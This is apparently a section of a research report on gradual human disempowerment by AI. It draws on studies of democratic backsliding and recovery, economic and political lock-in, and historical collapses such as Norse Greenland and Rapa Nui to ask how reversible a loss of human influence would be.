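### Why citizens may let it happen

In *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2019) use a formal model to ask how small steps can lead to catastrophe when the people they harm could have reacted earlier. They define backsliding as taking every opportunity to reduce citizens' ability to remove the government democratically. In the model, the incumbent wants to stay in office, while citizens compare the incumbent with the opposition and can turn against an incumbent who backslides.

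That threat works only if the incumbent has a better chance of staying in office by respecting the rules than by weakening them. The percentages below are illustrative and don't come from the model:

| Situation | Chance of staying in office if the incumbent respects the rules | Chance if the incumbent weakens them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposition is moderately appealing | 60% | 30% | The incumbent respects the rules |
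| "Populism": citizens find the incumbent highly appealing | 80% | 90% | The incumbent backslides with citizens' consent |
| "Polarization": citizens oppose the incumbent whoever the challenger is | 5% | 40% | The incumbent backslides to survive |

Luo and Przeworski conclude that democracy is safe when opposition politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive. Citizens also have to give appealing incumbents some security in office, because a leader who expects to lose anyway has nothing to gain from behaving well.

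In the populist case, citizens know what the incumbent is doing and accept it, though they may regret this once they can no longer do anything about it. Suppose the opposition needs 50% of the vote to win, and each step by the government raises that threshold by two percentage points. No single step seems worth a national crisis, but after ten steps the opposition needs 70%. If its support has meanwhile grown from 45% to 60%, it would win easily under the original rules but loses under the new ones. It never had enough votes to win, because the threshold rose faster than its support.

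Governments can also disguise the removal of a political check. Hungary removed many senior judges by lowering their retirement age from 70 to 62, which could pass for a pension reform. The European Union's top court ruled against the change in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts.

A government can become more popular by weakening political checks less than it threatened to. In the model in Grillo and Prato's *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, citizens judge leaders against what they expected of them. If a president threatens to dismiss every judge on a court and then dismisses three, voters who value the court may feel relieved and reward the president for restraint. This can happen even when most citizens and most politicians value democracy for its own sake.

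### What voters will trade for democratic principles

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested whether American voters would punish undemocratic behavior. They asked a nationally representative sample to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates who differed in party, policies and background. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring rulings by judges from the other party or prosecuting journalists who criticized the governor. Graham and Svolik assigned these positions at random, so they could measure how many votes candidates lost by taking each one.

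Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of their vote share on average. The loss was only 3.5% in contests that resembled real elections, where the two candidates usually come from different parties and favor different policies. A candidate who could otherwise expect 55% of the vote would still win after such a loss. Only about 13% of respondents were willing to abandon their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position when that meant voting for the other party. Supporters of both parties were also stricter with the other side's candidates than with their own.

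The Niskanen Center's *Why Do Americans Accept Democratic Backsliding*, an interview with Graham, adds that growing ideological differences have made voters less willing to put democracy first. The further apart the parties are, the more a voter gives up by switching parties.

Choosing between imaginary candidates has no consequences, so people might behave differently in a real election. Graham and Svolik therefore also studied Montana's 2017 special election for the US House. The Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist the evening before election day, when many people had already voted by mail. Graham and Svolik compared early votes with those cast on election day and found that voters punished Gianforte, who still won, mainly in politically moderate precincts.

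The experiment may overstate how much voters punish real backsliding, because respondents read a plain description of each violation, while real governments dispute what they have done and offer reasons for it. However, voters could punish a leader's long record of violations more than respondents punished a single position.

### How common backsliding is

V-Dem draws on ratings by more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and the strength of courts and legislatures. The *Democracy Report 2026* gives these figures:

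| Measure | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming less democratic | 12 | 44 |
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Share of the world's people in countries becoming less democratic | 9% | 41% |
| Share of the world's people in democracies | 50% | 26% |

These counts cover more than backsliding. V-Dem's term, autocratization, means any substantial move away from democracy, including military coups and dictatorships that grow harsher. Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those no longer are. Eight of the other 13 joined the list only in the past two years, so it is too early to know whether they will remain democracies.

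Media censorship is the most common tactic and has worsened in 32 of the 44 countries. Repression of civil society has worsened in 30, compared with 22 of 45 a year earlier. This repression weakens the associations that would organize resistance.

Nord and colleagues also report that the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in more than 50 years. Its score for legislative checks on the president fell by a third in one year, to the lowest level in over a century, while its scores for elections stayed about the same. If those ratings are right, the country has become much less able to restrain a president, though it can still replace one through elections.

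Researchers disagree about how well expert ratings measure the worldwide trend. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng pointed out that more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, have changed much less. Experts may have become more pessimistic. In a later reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, they said they aimed to start a debate rather than settle how global democracy has changed. This dispute matters more for worldwide averages than for countries such as Hungary, where the government openly changed the constitution and electoral law.

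### How often countries recover

If backsliding always removed the means of correcting it, countries would rarely recover. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, found that many do. They used V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which also runs from 0 to 1 but leaves out most of the checks on the executive. They counted a reversal, which they later called a U-turn, in three steps:

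1. The index falls by at least 0.01 in one year and at least 0.10 in total.
2. The fall ends. This happens when the index rises by 0.03 in a year or by 0.10 over five years, or when it barely moves for five years.
3. Within five years of the last decline, a recovery of at least 0.10 begins.

A country that fell from 0.80 to 0.60 and climbed back to 0.75 would count. It would also count as a restored democracy, because it finished within 0.10 of where it started.

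By these rules, 98 of the 204 declines that ended between 1900 and 2022 turned into recoveries, or 48%. Since 1994, 32 of 46 have done so, or 70%. In the published version of the study (2025), these shares are 52% and 73%, and 90% of recoveries restored or improved on the original level of democracy.

This is the best evidence against the claim that backsliding is generally irreversible, but the 70% figure overstates how often democracies recover because it leaves out 40 declines still under way in 2022. If none of them were reversed, the share since 1994 would drop to 37%. A decline that lasts decades is also more likely to be left out than one that ends quickly, so the finished cases may be the ones that were easier to reverse.

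The figure also includes countries that were never democratic, so a dictatorship that becomes harsher and then relaxes counts as a U-turn. A V-Dem policy brief that covers only democracies finds that recovery after a breakdown is becoming more common, and that democracy returned after 54% of the breakdowns of the past 30 years. These cases make up 42% of all declines that began in democracies in that period, including those that never led to a breakdown.

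Most recoveries came only after democracy had failed. In the 2024 draft, 44 U-turns began in democracies, and 39 of those countries stopped being democratic for a while. Their ordinary checks didn't stop the decline in time, but people later reversed it in other ways. Some had outside help, including European countries that the Allies liberated from Nazi occupation.

Nord and colleagues chose their five-year limit because most countries hold an election within that time, but they admit that it is arbitrary. Even when a recovery follows a decline within five years, people may not have been reacting to the decline.

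*Why Democracies Survive* argues from evidence for 1920 to 2019 that democracies have survived backsliding more often than they have broken down, especially in wealthy countries. By V-Dem's count, however, 15 of the 28 democracies now in decline have already broken down. Part of this difference probably comes from how large a decline must be to count as backsliding, since democracies survive small declines more easily.

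### How long recoveries last

Bianchi and colleagues object that recent recoveries rarely last. They looked at 21 U-turns since 1994 that returned a country to democracy. Five ended in 2022, too recently to judge. Of the other 16, only Mali and Malawi held their recovered level for five years, and both stopped being democratic in the sixth year. (They report a success rate of 10.5%, but two out of 16 is 12.5%.) By their figures, about 80% of such recoveries before 1994 lasted.

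Their test is strict, however, because a recovery fails if the index drops by more than 0.05 within five years, half the decline that V-Dem considers substantial. A country could fail the test and still be a healthy democracy. Their results suggest that recoveries have become unstable, but not that nearly 90% of them ended in another breakdown.

Bianchi and colleagues give several reasons for this instability. Loyalists appointed by the old government can block reforms, and foreign governments now do less to support democracy. New leaders may also want to keep the powers they inherit. Hakainde Hichilema, who had been jailed by a previous government, won Zambia's presidency in 2021 and promised to restore democracy. His government decriminalized criticism of the president but later stopped opposition parties from organizing, and V-Dem moved Zambia back into the autocratic category in 2025.

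### Removing a government and restoring institutions

Poland's voters removed the PiS government in 2023, before democracy had broken down. The new prime minister, Donald Tusk, still couldn't undo much of what PiS had done. PiS had refused to recognize judges chosen by the previous government and had put loyalists on the Constitutional Tribunal. The Tribunal now obstructed efforts to free public media from party control. When parliament passed bills to reform the Tribunal, President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, blocked them. Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the lower house, and Tusk's coalition had fewer seats than that. In June 2025, another candidate backed by PiS won the presidency, so the obstacle remained.

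Tusk could have removed the loyalists faster by ignoring the rules that protected them, but that would have weakened respect for the law and given the next government a precedent for doing the same. Restoring checks lawfully takes longer than removing them unlawfully, which supports the premise that the capacity to correct course takes longer to rebuild than to lose. V-Dem's index for Poland has risen by 0.23 since 2022, but in 2025 it was still below its 2015 level.

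Hungary's decline was deeper and longer. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index had fallen by 0.45 since 2009, the largest drop of any decline still under way in 2025, and V-Dem had classified the country as an autocracy since 2018. Opposition parties could still compete in elections, but on unequal terms.

Even so, Orbán lost the election of April 2026. The Tisza party won more than two-thirds of the seats under Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider who had entered opposition politics only two years earlier. The electoral rules that had enlarged Fidesz's majorities also enlarged Tisza's. Voters could still remove the government after it had spent 16 years weakening nearly every check on its power, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the loop.

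In Hungary too, loyalists whom Fidesz had appointed to long terms as judges and officials were still in office when the government changed. Magyar called on the president, whom the Fidesz majority had elected, to resign. But the new government had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, which gave it a lawful way around such obstacles that Tusk lacked. In this respect, Hungary's institutions may be easier to repair than Poland's, although they suffered more damage.

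The same majority leaves few checks on Magyar's government, much as Fidesz's did in 2010. Hungary's chances of recovery will depend partly on whether its new leaders give up some of the power they have won. V-Dem's scores for 2025 predate the election, and one change of government wouldn't yet meet Bianchi and colleagues' test of a lasting recovery.

### What carries over to AI

Gradual disempowerment could also advance through small steps that are each defensible on their own, and each step could weaken the bodies able to stop the next. Luo and Przeworski's populist case may be the closest parallel, because people could knowingly accept a loss of influence in return for something they like. Claude's users, for example, gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Poland's experience suggests that a society could stop handing decisions to AI and still need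 years to rebuild its institutions.

The biggest difference between democratic backsliding and growing reliance on AI is that backsliding has an identifiable incumbent. Hungarians who disagreed about almost everything else could unite to vote Orbán out on a known date. No equivalent vote could reverse thousands of separate decisions by companies, agencies and households to rely on AI. Incumbents can also lose power through their own mistakes. *Democracy in Trouble*, which compares countries where democracy survived with similar ones where it didn't, finds that where democracy survived, leaders had made critical errors that cost them their positions. Reliance on AI can't end this way because no one directs it.

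Correction could also be easier without an incumbent to oppose it. PiS and Fidesz placed loyalists where they could block reform, but an agency that handed decisions to AI to save money might take those decisions back without having to defeat anyone. It would still need staff who could do the work, and companies that profited from the arrangement might resist.

Recovery from backsliding has also depended on people the government needed. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. Orbán, too, needed officials to run elections and carry out orders. The recovery rates that Nord and colleagues found come from cases in which rulers needed human cooperation, so they may overstate the chance of recovery in a world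 where AI could replace that cooperation.

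## Technological lock-in and practical irreversibility

Poland's new government wanted to restore the courts but lacked the votes. Other changes persist for different reasons. Some can't be undone at all, such as when pollution wipes out a fish that lives in only one river. Others can be undone only with great effort. In 1886, railroads in the American South moved one rail along more than 11,000 miles of track so that their trains could run on northern lines. Crews did most of the work in two days, after months of preparation.

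A change can also persist through practical irreversibility, which means that it could in principle be undone but nobody has the means or incentive to undo it. For example, if every insurer replaced its claims staff with AI and customers came to regret it, an insurer that rehired people on its own would have higher costs than its rivals. Most losses in gradual disempowerment would be of this kind, since people could in principle take decisions back from AI. Economists study a similar problem called lock-in, in which an earlier choice persists because switching has become too costly, even if an alternative would be better.

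### How chance can decide a market

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur modeled lock-in with two technologies, A and B, competing for users who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose once. Half of the users value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value, for example because more people can repair it.

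Suppose 50 people use technology A and 30 use technology B, and each user adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Someone who values A at 8 and B at 10 before counting other users would get 8 + 5 = 13 from A and 10 + 3 = 13 from B. If one more person adopts A, it becomes the better choice even for those who naturally prefer B. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the critical lead is the strength of a user's preference divided by the value each adopter adds, here 2/0.1 = 20. Once A leads by more than 20, every new user chooses A and its lead can only grow.

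At the start, each technology has an even chance of winning. If A happens to get ten users ahead, its chance rises to about 74%, although nothing about the technology has changed. On average, about 440 users arrive before one side wins. (Both figures assume that users who find the two equal follow their natural preference.)

Small incentives stop working after that. When A leads by 100, people who naturally prefer B still get 8 more from A, so a subsidy of 1 for choosing B would not change their choice. When A leads by 1,000, they get 98 more from A.

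Lock-in isn't inevitable, even when popularity makes a technology better. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which presents an earlier version of the model, Arthur (1983) notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of popularity level off. In the example, if only the first 15 adopters of a technology added value, popularity could add at most 1.5. That is too little to outweigh a preference worth 2, so both technologies would survive.

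Arthur also used the example of drivers on an island who must all choose the same side of the road. Once most of them drive on the left, nobody gains by switching alone. But a government can move everyone at once, as Sweden's did when it switched from left to right on a Sunday in September 1967.

### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter because its metal arms kept jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs that didn't jam were appearing.

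Then typists learned to type on Remington's layout without looking at the keys. Employers bought the machines that typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that employers had. Manufacturers adapted because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists couldn't easily retrain. By the mid-1890s, the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the technical reason for it was disappearing.

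David called the QWERTY keyboard layout "the wrong system." August Dvorak had patented a different layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) examined typing experiments and the early competition between keyboards in *The Fable of the Keys* and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. The Navy study is a poor basis for David's claim because its two groups of typists weren't comparable. It also measured the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days of training but averaged the QWERTY group's over the first four and last four days, which makes the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller.

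David's account of how the industry converged on one keyboard is still plausible, but QWERTY is weak evidence that markets get stuck with bad technology. Laboratory evidence also supports the critics. In experiments described in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. However, people in a laboratory can change products without retraining a workforce.

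### What a claim of harmful lock-in has to show

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, meaning the influence of earlier choices on later ones. They illustrate these degrees with the contest between the VHS and Betamax videocassette formats. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Degree | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
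| First | An early choice lasts, but it was no worse than the alternatives | The formats were equally good, and chance favored VHS |
| Second | The choice proved worse, but nobody could have known | Betamax later improved in ways that early buyers couldn't foresee |
| Third | People knew of a better option and could have had it, but didn't take it | Everyone would gain by switching to Betamax together, but nobody wants to switch alone |

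A claim that a market is stuck in an avoidable mistake requires showing third-degree path dependence. Evidence that history matters, or that people regret a choice, isn't enough. Liebowitz and Margolis would call staying put the right decision if organizing a switch would cost more than it gained.

Liebowitz and Margolis consider third-degree path dependence rare because someone who knows of a better technology can usually profit from it. Its owner can sell at a loss to early users and recover the money later. The history of video recorders supports this view. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS outsold it within months of arriving in 1977, mainly because the larger VHS cassette allowed longer recordings.

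Arthur's model leaves out this remedy because nobody owns the technologies in it. That assumption doesn't fit competition between AI companies, which can cut prices to win customers, but it fits the choice between AI and human judgment much better. No company owns human judgment, so no company can expect to profit from paying an agency to keep using it.

### Why politics may lock in more firmly

The political scientist Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that whatever the merits of this critique for markets, it has little force in politics. Four features of politics make early choices reinforce themselves:

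- People's efforts usually succeed only if others join in, so they back whatever they expect others to back.
- Laws and institutions bind everyone, and people build careers and organizations around them.
- Those who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their own favor.
- Results are hard to measure and to trace to a cause, so people can keep mistaken beliefs for a long time.

Governments also face weaker pressure to correct mistakes than companies do. A badly run company loses customers to rivals, but a benefits agency has no rivals. Politicians face opposition to a reform now, while its benefits may come after they have left office. In 1981, Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to deal with Social Security's long-term finances because he didn't want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Lawmakers also often make rules hard to change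 so that their opponents can't undo them.

Pierson also rejects the idea that only avoidable mistakes matter. An unforeseeable mistake may not be anyone's fault, but it can still determine how a society develops. This is a strong reply in the case of gradual disempowerment, since people who lost their influence through an honest mistake would be just as badly off as if the mistake had been avoidable.

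Pierson's case rests mostly on reasoning about how politics works, not on measurements of how often it gets stuck. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets, but they acknowledged that less is known outside them and offered little evidence there either way. Governments can also do things that markets can't. Pierson cites Britain's change to metric units as an exception to his argument. The change was easy for each person but required everyone to switch together.

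The same inertia can protect a society's capacity to respond. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's finding that ten of 40 very large American associations founded before 1900 still enrolled more than 1% of the population a century or more later. Courts and election rules are also hard to change, which is partly why Orbán needed years to weaken them in Hungary.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that a new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what controls it needs. By the time the effects are clear, people and institutions have adjusted to the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups with an interest in keeping the technology then obstruct attempts to control it.

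Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it at little expense. A tax office that wanted to use AI to assess returns could start with one region and keep assessors in the others. It could then compare the results, and if the AI did badly, the office would still have people who knew the work. If it converted every region at once, it would save more money at first but lose the comparison and the assessors.

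The dilemma describes a tendency and has exceptions. For example, governments limited CFCs after industry had come to depend on them.

### Dependence on AI suppliers

Governments have begun to rely on a small number of AI companies. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered US federal agencies a year's use of their AI for a nominal $1, and Google offered its own for 47 cents. Liebowitz and Margolis would see healthy competition, because several companies were paying to attract early users. In Arthur's model, though, early users decide the outcome. An agency that had rebuilt its work around a $1 product would find it hard to refuse a much higher price later.

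Cloud computing, through which many organizations buy AI, suggests how lock-in could develop. In July 2025, Britain's competition regulator reported that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the British market, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Some customers probably stayed because they were satisfied, but the regulator attributed the low switching rate partly to technical barriers and fees for moving data.

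Attempts to leave a supplier show that switching is slow but possible. In February 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI and gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the order. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has been replacing Microsoft's office software, a much older kind of dependence. By October 2025, it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source programs. Munich made a similar change over about a decade but decided in 2017 to go back to Microsoft.

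In the Defense Department's case, the government would have replaced one company's AI with another's. Returning work from AI to people is a different kind of reversal, and it seems easiest soon after the change. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI system was answering calls. Call volumes rose, the union objected, and in August the bank apologized and let the workers stay. The bank still had staff who knew the job. A few years later, it would have had to recruit and train replacements, and fewer people might have had the skills.

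Some public bodies have cut back the manual procedure itself. In 2024, Texas began using software to score most written answers in its school tests. It needed fewer than 2,000 temporary human scorers, compared with about 6,000 the year before. People still rescored about a quarter of the answers, which kept some people practiced in scoring and gave the state a way to detect errors. Texas could probably rebuild the full procedure, because it had trained temporary scorers every year.

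A manual procedure that survives may still handle too little work to replace an automated system. In September 2025, a cyberattack disabled check-in software at several European airports. Staff in Brussels checked passengers in by hand, and the airport asked airlines to cancel half of one day's departures. The software wasn't AI, but the problem would be the same if an AI system had to be shut off.

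These cases show growing dependence and real switching costs, but none shows a public body that wanted to return to human work and couldn't.

### MacAskill on persistent path dependence

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that events this century could shape civilization for as long as it lasts. He uses "lock-in" more broadly than economists do, to include cases where rulers could change course but never will. He considers a feature of the future locked in once an event has greatly reduced the uncertainty about how that feature will turn out.

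MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove each of the limits that have always made power change hands: rulers die, their successors want different things, and the institutions they leave behind drift from their original purpose. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. If later versions seemed to be drifting, officials could load the original and use it to check them. Rulers might also live indefinitely, as digital minds or through medicine, or design successors who shared their values.

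Other sources of change could disappear. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and a society that had already made every important invention would face no more upheavals from new ones.

A ruler wouldn't need all of this at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity," a government secure for ten years uses that time to become secure for another 20, then 40, and so on. For lock-in to be permanent, the risk of losing power must shrink fast enough from one period to the next. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the government would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, but it would eventually fall. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, its chance of lasting forever would be about 81%.

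MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, in how valuable the future will be. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgment that assumes AI will soon match people at nearly all cognitive work and cause explosive technological progress.

The scenario also requires AI that follows its instructions indefinitely. If people could build such AI, they could use it to protect elections or the right to amend a constitution, so it could preserve a society's ability to change course as well as destroy it. The US Constitution, which MacAskill uses as an example of persistence, has lasted more than two centuries partly because people could amend it.

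Rulers lock in their power on purpose, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. But lock-in could follow disempowerment, because a population that had already lost most of its influence could do little to stop a government from making the loss permanent.

### Evidence against lock-in

The AI market has so far been unstable, which counts against lock-in to one company. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business use of language models fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Yet only 11% of the customers in its survey had changed suppliers in the past year, and most had moved to a newer model from the same company. The market leader can evidently change even while most existing customers keep their supplier.

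Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what a supplier can demand. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. An agency that uses such a model can switch hosting companies or keep an old version indefinitely. Customers of closed models can keep a version only as long as the supplier offers it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested and the company restored it for paying customers, but withdrew it again in February 2026.

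Competition and easy switching between AI suppliers give little reassurance about the choice between AI and people. Competition makes AI better and cheaper, and easy switching removes one reason to hesitate before adopting it. An agency could change suppliers every year and still lose the staff who once did the work.

Abandoned technologies are better evidence on that question. Oil companies began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s, and for decades refineries and car engines were designed around it. Governments still phased out leaded gasoline once its harm to health was clear and workable alternatives existed. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Drivers gave up very little, since unleaded gasoline did the same job. People would probably give up more by taking work back from AI, because they would have to accept slower or more expensive services in return for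 keeping their influence.

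## Past societies that failed to perceive or act on slow threats

Governments phased out leaded gasoline because they knew about the harm and had a substitute. Some past societies, by contrast, are famous for supposedly destroying themselves even though they could see the danger. These societies are a hard test of the loop because historians know roughly how each one ended. If a slow loss also destroys the means of correcting it, history should contain at least a few clear examples.

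### Diamond's four failures

The geographer Jared Diamond (2003), in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, sorted the ways in which groups fail to deal with a problem into four:

| Failure | One possible cause | Diamond's example |
|---|---|---|
| Not anticipating it | People rely on a misleading comparison | Vikings cleared Iceland's forests as they had in Norway, where the soil is heavy clay. Iceland's light volcanic soil blew away |
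| Not perceiving it | Large ups and downs hide a slow trend | The Maya of Yucatán had trouble telling that their climate was getting drier |
| Not trying to solve it | A few people gain a lot, while the many who lose each lose a little | Mining companies in Montana extracted the ore, then declared bankruptcy to avoid cleaning up |
| Not succeeding | The remedy is too difficult, expensive or late | Montana can't get rid of leafy spurge, a weed with roots 20 feet deep |

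Diamond thinks the third failure may be the most common. It is more likely when powerful people can protect themselves from the consequences, as rich Americans do by living in gated compounds and drinking bottled water.

None of these failures is enough to create the loop, because a society can fail in any of these ways without losing its ability to correct course. Montana, for example, can fight the next weed as well as it fought this one.

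The anthropologist Joseph Tainter doubted that complex societies would stand by while their resources ran out, since they are best at organizing labor and resources. Diamond replied that they clearly had done so. But his leading example was Easter Island, and the evidence about it has since changed.

### Tainter's diminishing returns

Tainter's own explanation of collapse is closer to the loop this report describes. Tainter (2006) argues in *Social complexity and sustainability* that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add specialists, rules and layers of administration, which usually works but costs money every year afterward. Because people try the cheap solutions first, later ones cost more for the same benefit.

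Suppose a state collects 100 a year in taxes and spends 40. Solving its first new problem adds 10 to its yearly costs, the second adds 15 and the third adds 20. That leaves 15 in what Deutsch calls uncommitted resources. Solving a fourth problem would add 25, which the state can't afford even if the problem is no worse than the first.

Tainter's measurements are less convincing than this reasoning. He reports that US health care became nearly 60% less productive between 1930 and 1982, measuring productivity as life expectancy divided by the share of national income spent on health. If life expectancy rose from 60 to 75 years while spending rose from 4% to 10%, this index would fall by half, even though people lived 15 years longer.

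Tainter's main historical case is Rome. Between 235 and 284, the empire had 26 legitimate emperors, perhaps 50 usurpers and almost constant war. The emperors Diocletian and Constantine responded by doubling the army and enlarging the government. In his account, the higher taxes drove peasants off their land, which reduced the harvests that paid for the army. In 476, Germanic troops whom the western government could no longer pay overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

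The eastern half of the Roman Empire went through the same reforms and survived for nearly another thousand years, so high costs alone can't explain why the West fell. The East was richer and harder to invade. Archaeologists have also found thriving fourth-century farms in Syria and North Africa, so taxes didn't ruin the countryside everywhere.

The Eastern Roman Empire, which historians call the Byzantine Empire, later faced a similar crisis and simplified its institutions. By the mid-seventh century, it had lost Syria, Palestine and Egypt, its richest provinces. It halved soldiers' pay in 616 and again around 659. According to Tainter, it then gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service and merged provincial administration into the army. Education shrank to little more than basic reading and arithmetic. After 840, the empire nearly doubled in size.

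Historians disagree about when the land grants began, but the Byzantine recovery suggests that a state can lose much of its income and still escape the loop by needing less revenue. The government did this by relying more on ordinary people, who fought better for their own farms.

### Norse Greenland

Norse settlers from Iceland founded the Eastern and Western Settlements in Greenland in the 980s. Together the settlements probably never had more than a few thousand people. The Norse had left the Western Settlement by about 1400 and the Eastern Settlement by the end of that century. The last written record of the Greenland Norse describes a wedding in 1408.

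In the older story, which Diamond later made famous, the Greenland Norse died because they wouldn't adapt. As the climate cooled, they kept raising cattle and building churches, and they didn't learn from the Inuit how to hunt seals through the ice. Archaeologists have found some evidence of hunger, including the bones of butchered hunting dogs at one farm in the Western Settlement.

But the Norse did change what they ate. Food from the sea and food from the land leave different carbon isotopes in human bones. By this measure, the early settlers got roughly 20% of their food from the sea and some of the last generations got up to 80%, much of it seal. The bones don't show why. The Norse may have planned the change, or they may have eaten seal because the hay had failed and their animals had died.

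The Norse colony in Greenland suffered from changes it couldn't control. It bought iron and timber partly with walrus ivory, but from the 13th century European carvers could get more elephant ivory. In 1349 the plague reached Norway, the colony's main trading partner, and killed a large part of the population. Walrus remains in Europe suggest that Norse hunters were by then taking smaller animals from farther north, perhaps because they had depleted the nearer herds. The Norse would have noticed that fewer ships came, but they had no way to revive demand in Europe.

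The climate and the coastline were changing too. Greenland generally cooled from about the 13th century, although lake sediments near the Eastern Settlement give stronger evidence of drying than of cooling. Drying would also have reduced the hay. The sea rose because the growing ice sheet pressed the land down and its gravity pulled water toward the coast. In one model, the sea rose by up to about three meters over the life of the colony, enough to flood low-lying pasture.

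Diamond says the Norse Greenlanders had trouble recognizing that the climate was getting colder. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is plausible. Suppose temperatures fall by 1°C a century, with random year-to-year variation that has a standard deviation of 1°C. The standard error of a trend estimated from n years of records is about √12/n^1.5 degrees per year, so it would take about 78 years of records for the trend of 0.01 degrees per year to reach twice its standard error. The Norse had no thermometers with which to keep such records. But a farmer can respond to a bad harvest without detecting a trend, and the change in diet suggests that the Norse responded to many.

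The Greenland colony's decline may have weakened its ability to respond. With fewer ships arriving, the colony would have had less timber and iron for the boats it needed to hunt, trade or leave. Each family that left would also have made it harder to find crews for the hunts. However, nobody knows how many boats or hunters the colony had in its last decades. Archaeologists have found few valuables in the abandoned houses, which suggests that many people left in an orderly way, though no record of their arrival elsewhere survives.

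### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is a 164-square-kilometer Pacific island with more than 1,000 giant stone statues. Polynesians settled it around the 13th century, when palm forest covered much of it. According to Diamond, the islanders cut down every tree for canoes, firewood and moving statues, and their society then collapsed into cannibalism that left 90% of them dead. Versions of this story put the collapse in the 1600s and the earlier population at about 15,000. European visitors in the 1700s estimated that 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there.

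Researchers agree that the forest disappeared and that people helped destroy it. They disagree about whether the population then collapsed.

Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, looked for signs of a population collapse in the DNA of 15 islanders who were probably born before the 1860s. A collapse leaves traces because the survivors' descendants share more of their ancestors. The researchers estimated how the population had changed over 100 generations, then simulated histories with and without a collapse in the 1600s. Simulations in which the island lost half or more of its people didn't match the real genomes, and the best match had no collapse.

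This is strong evidence against the 80–90% loss that the collapse story requires, but weaker evidence against a smaller decline, such as the loss of a third. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues also stress that genomes can't show how much people damaged the island's environment.

Radiocarbon dates are harder to interpret. More people leave more charcoal and other datable remains, so archaeologists use the number of dates from a period as a rough guide to its population. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2020) used 244 dates and found several declines, including one between about 1450 and 1550, which it linked to a changing climate that left less food per person. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues, 2021) objected that converting radiocarbon ages to calendar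 years can create false peaks and dips in this period. It fitted four models to 201 dates, with and without effects from climate and forest loss. In all four, the population grew until Europeans arrived in 1722, but there were too few dates to tell which model was best.

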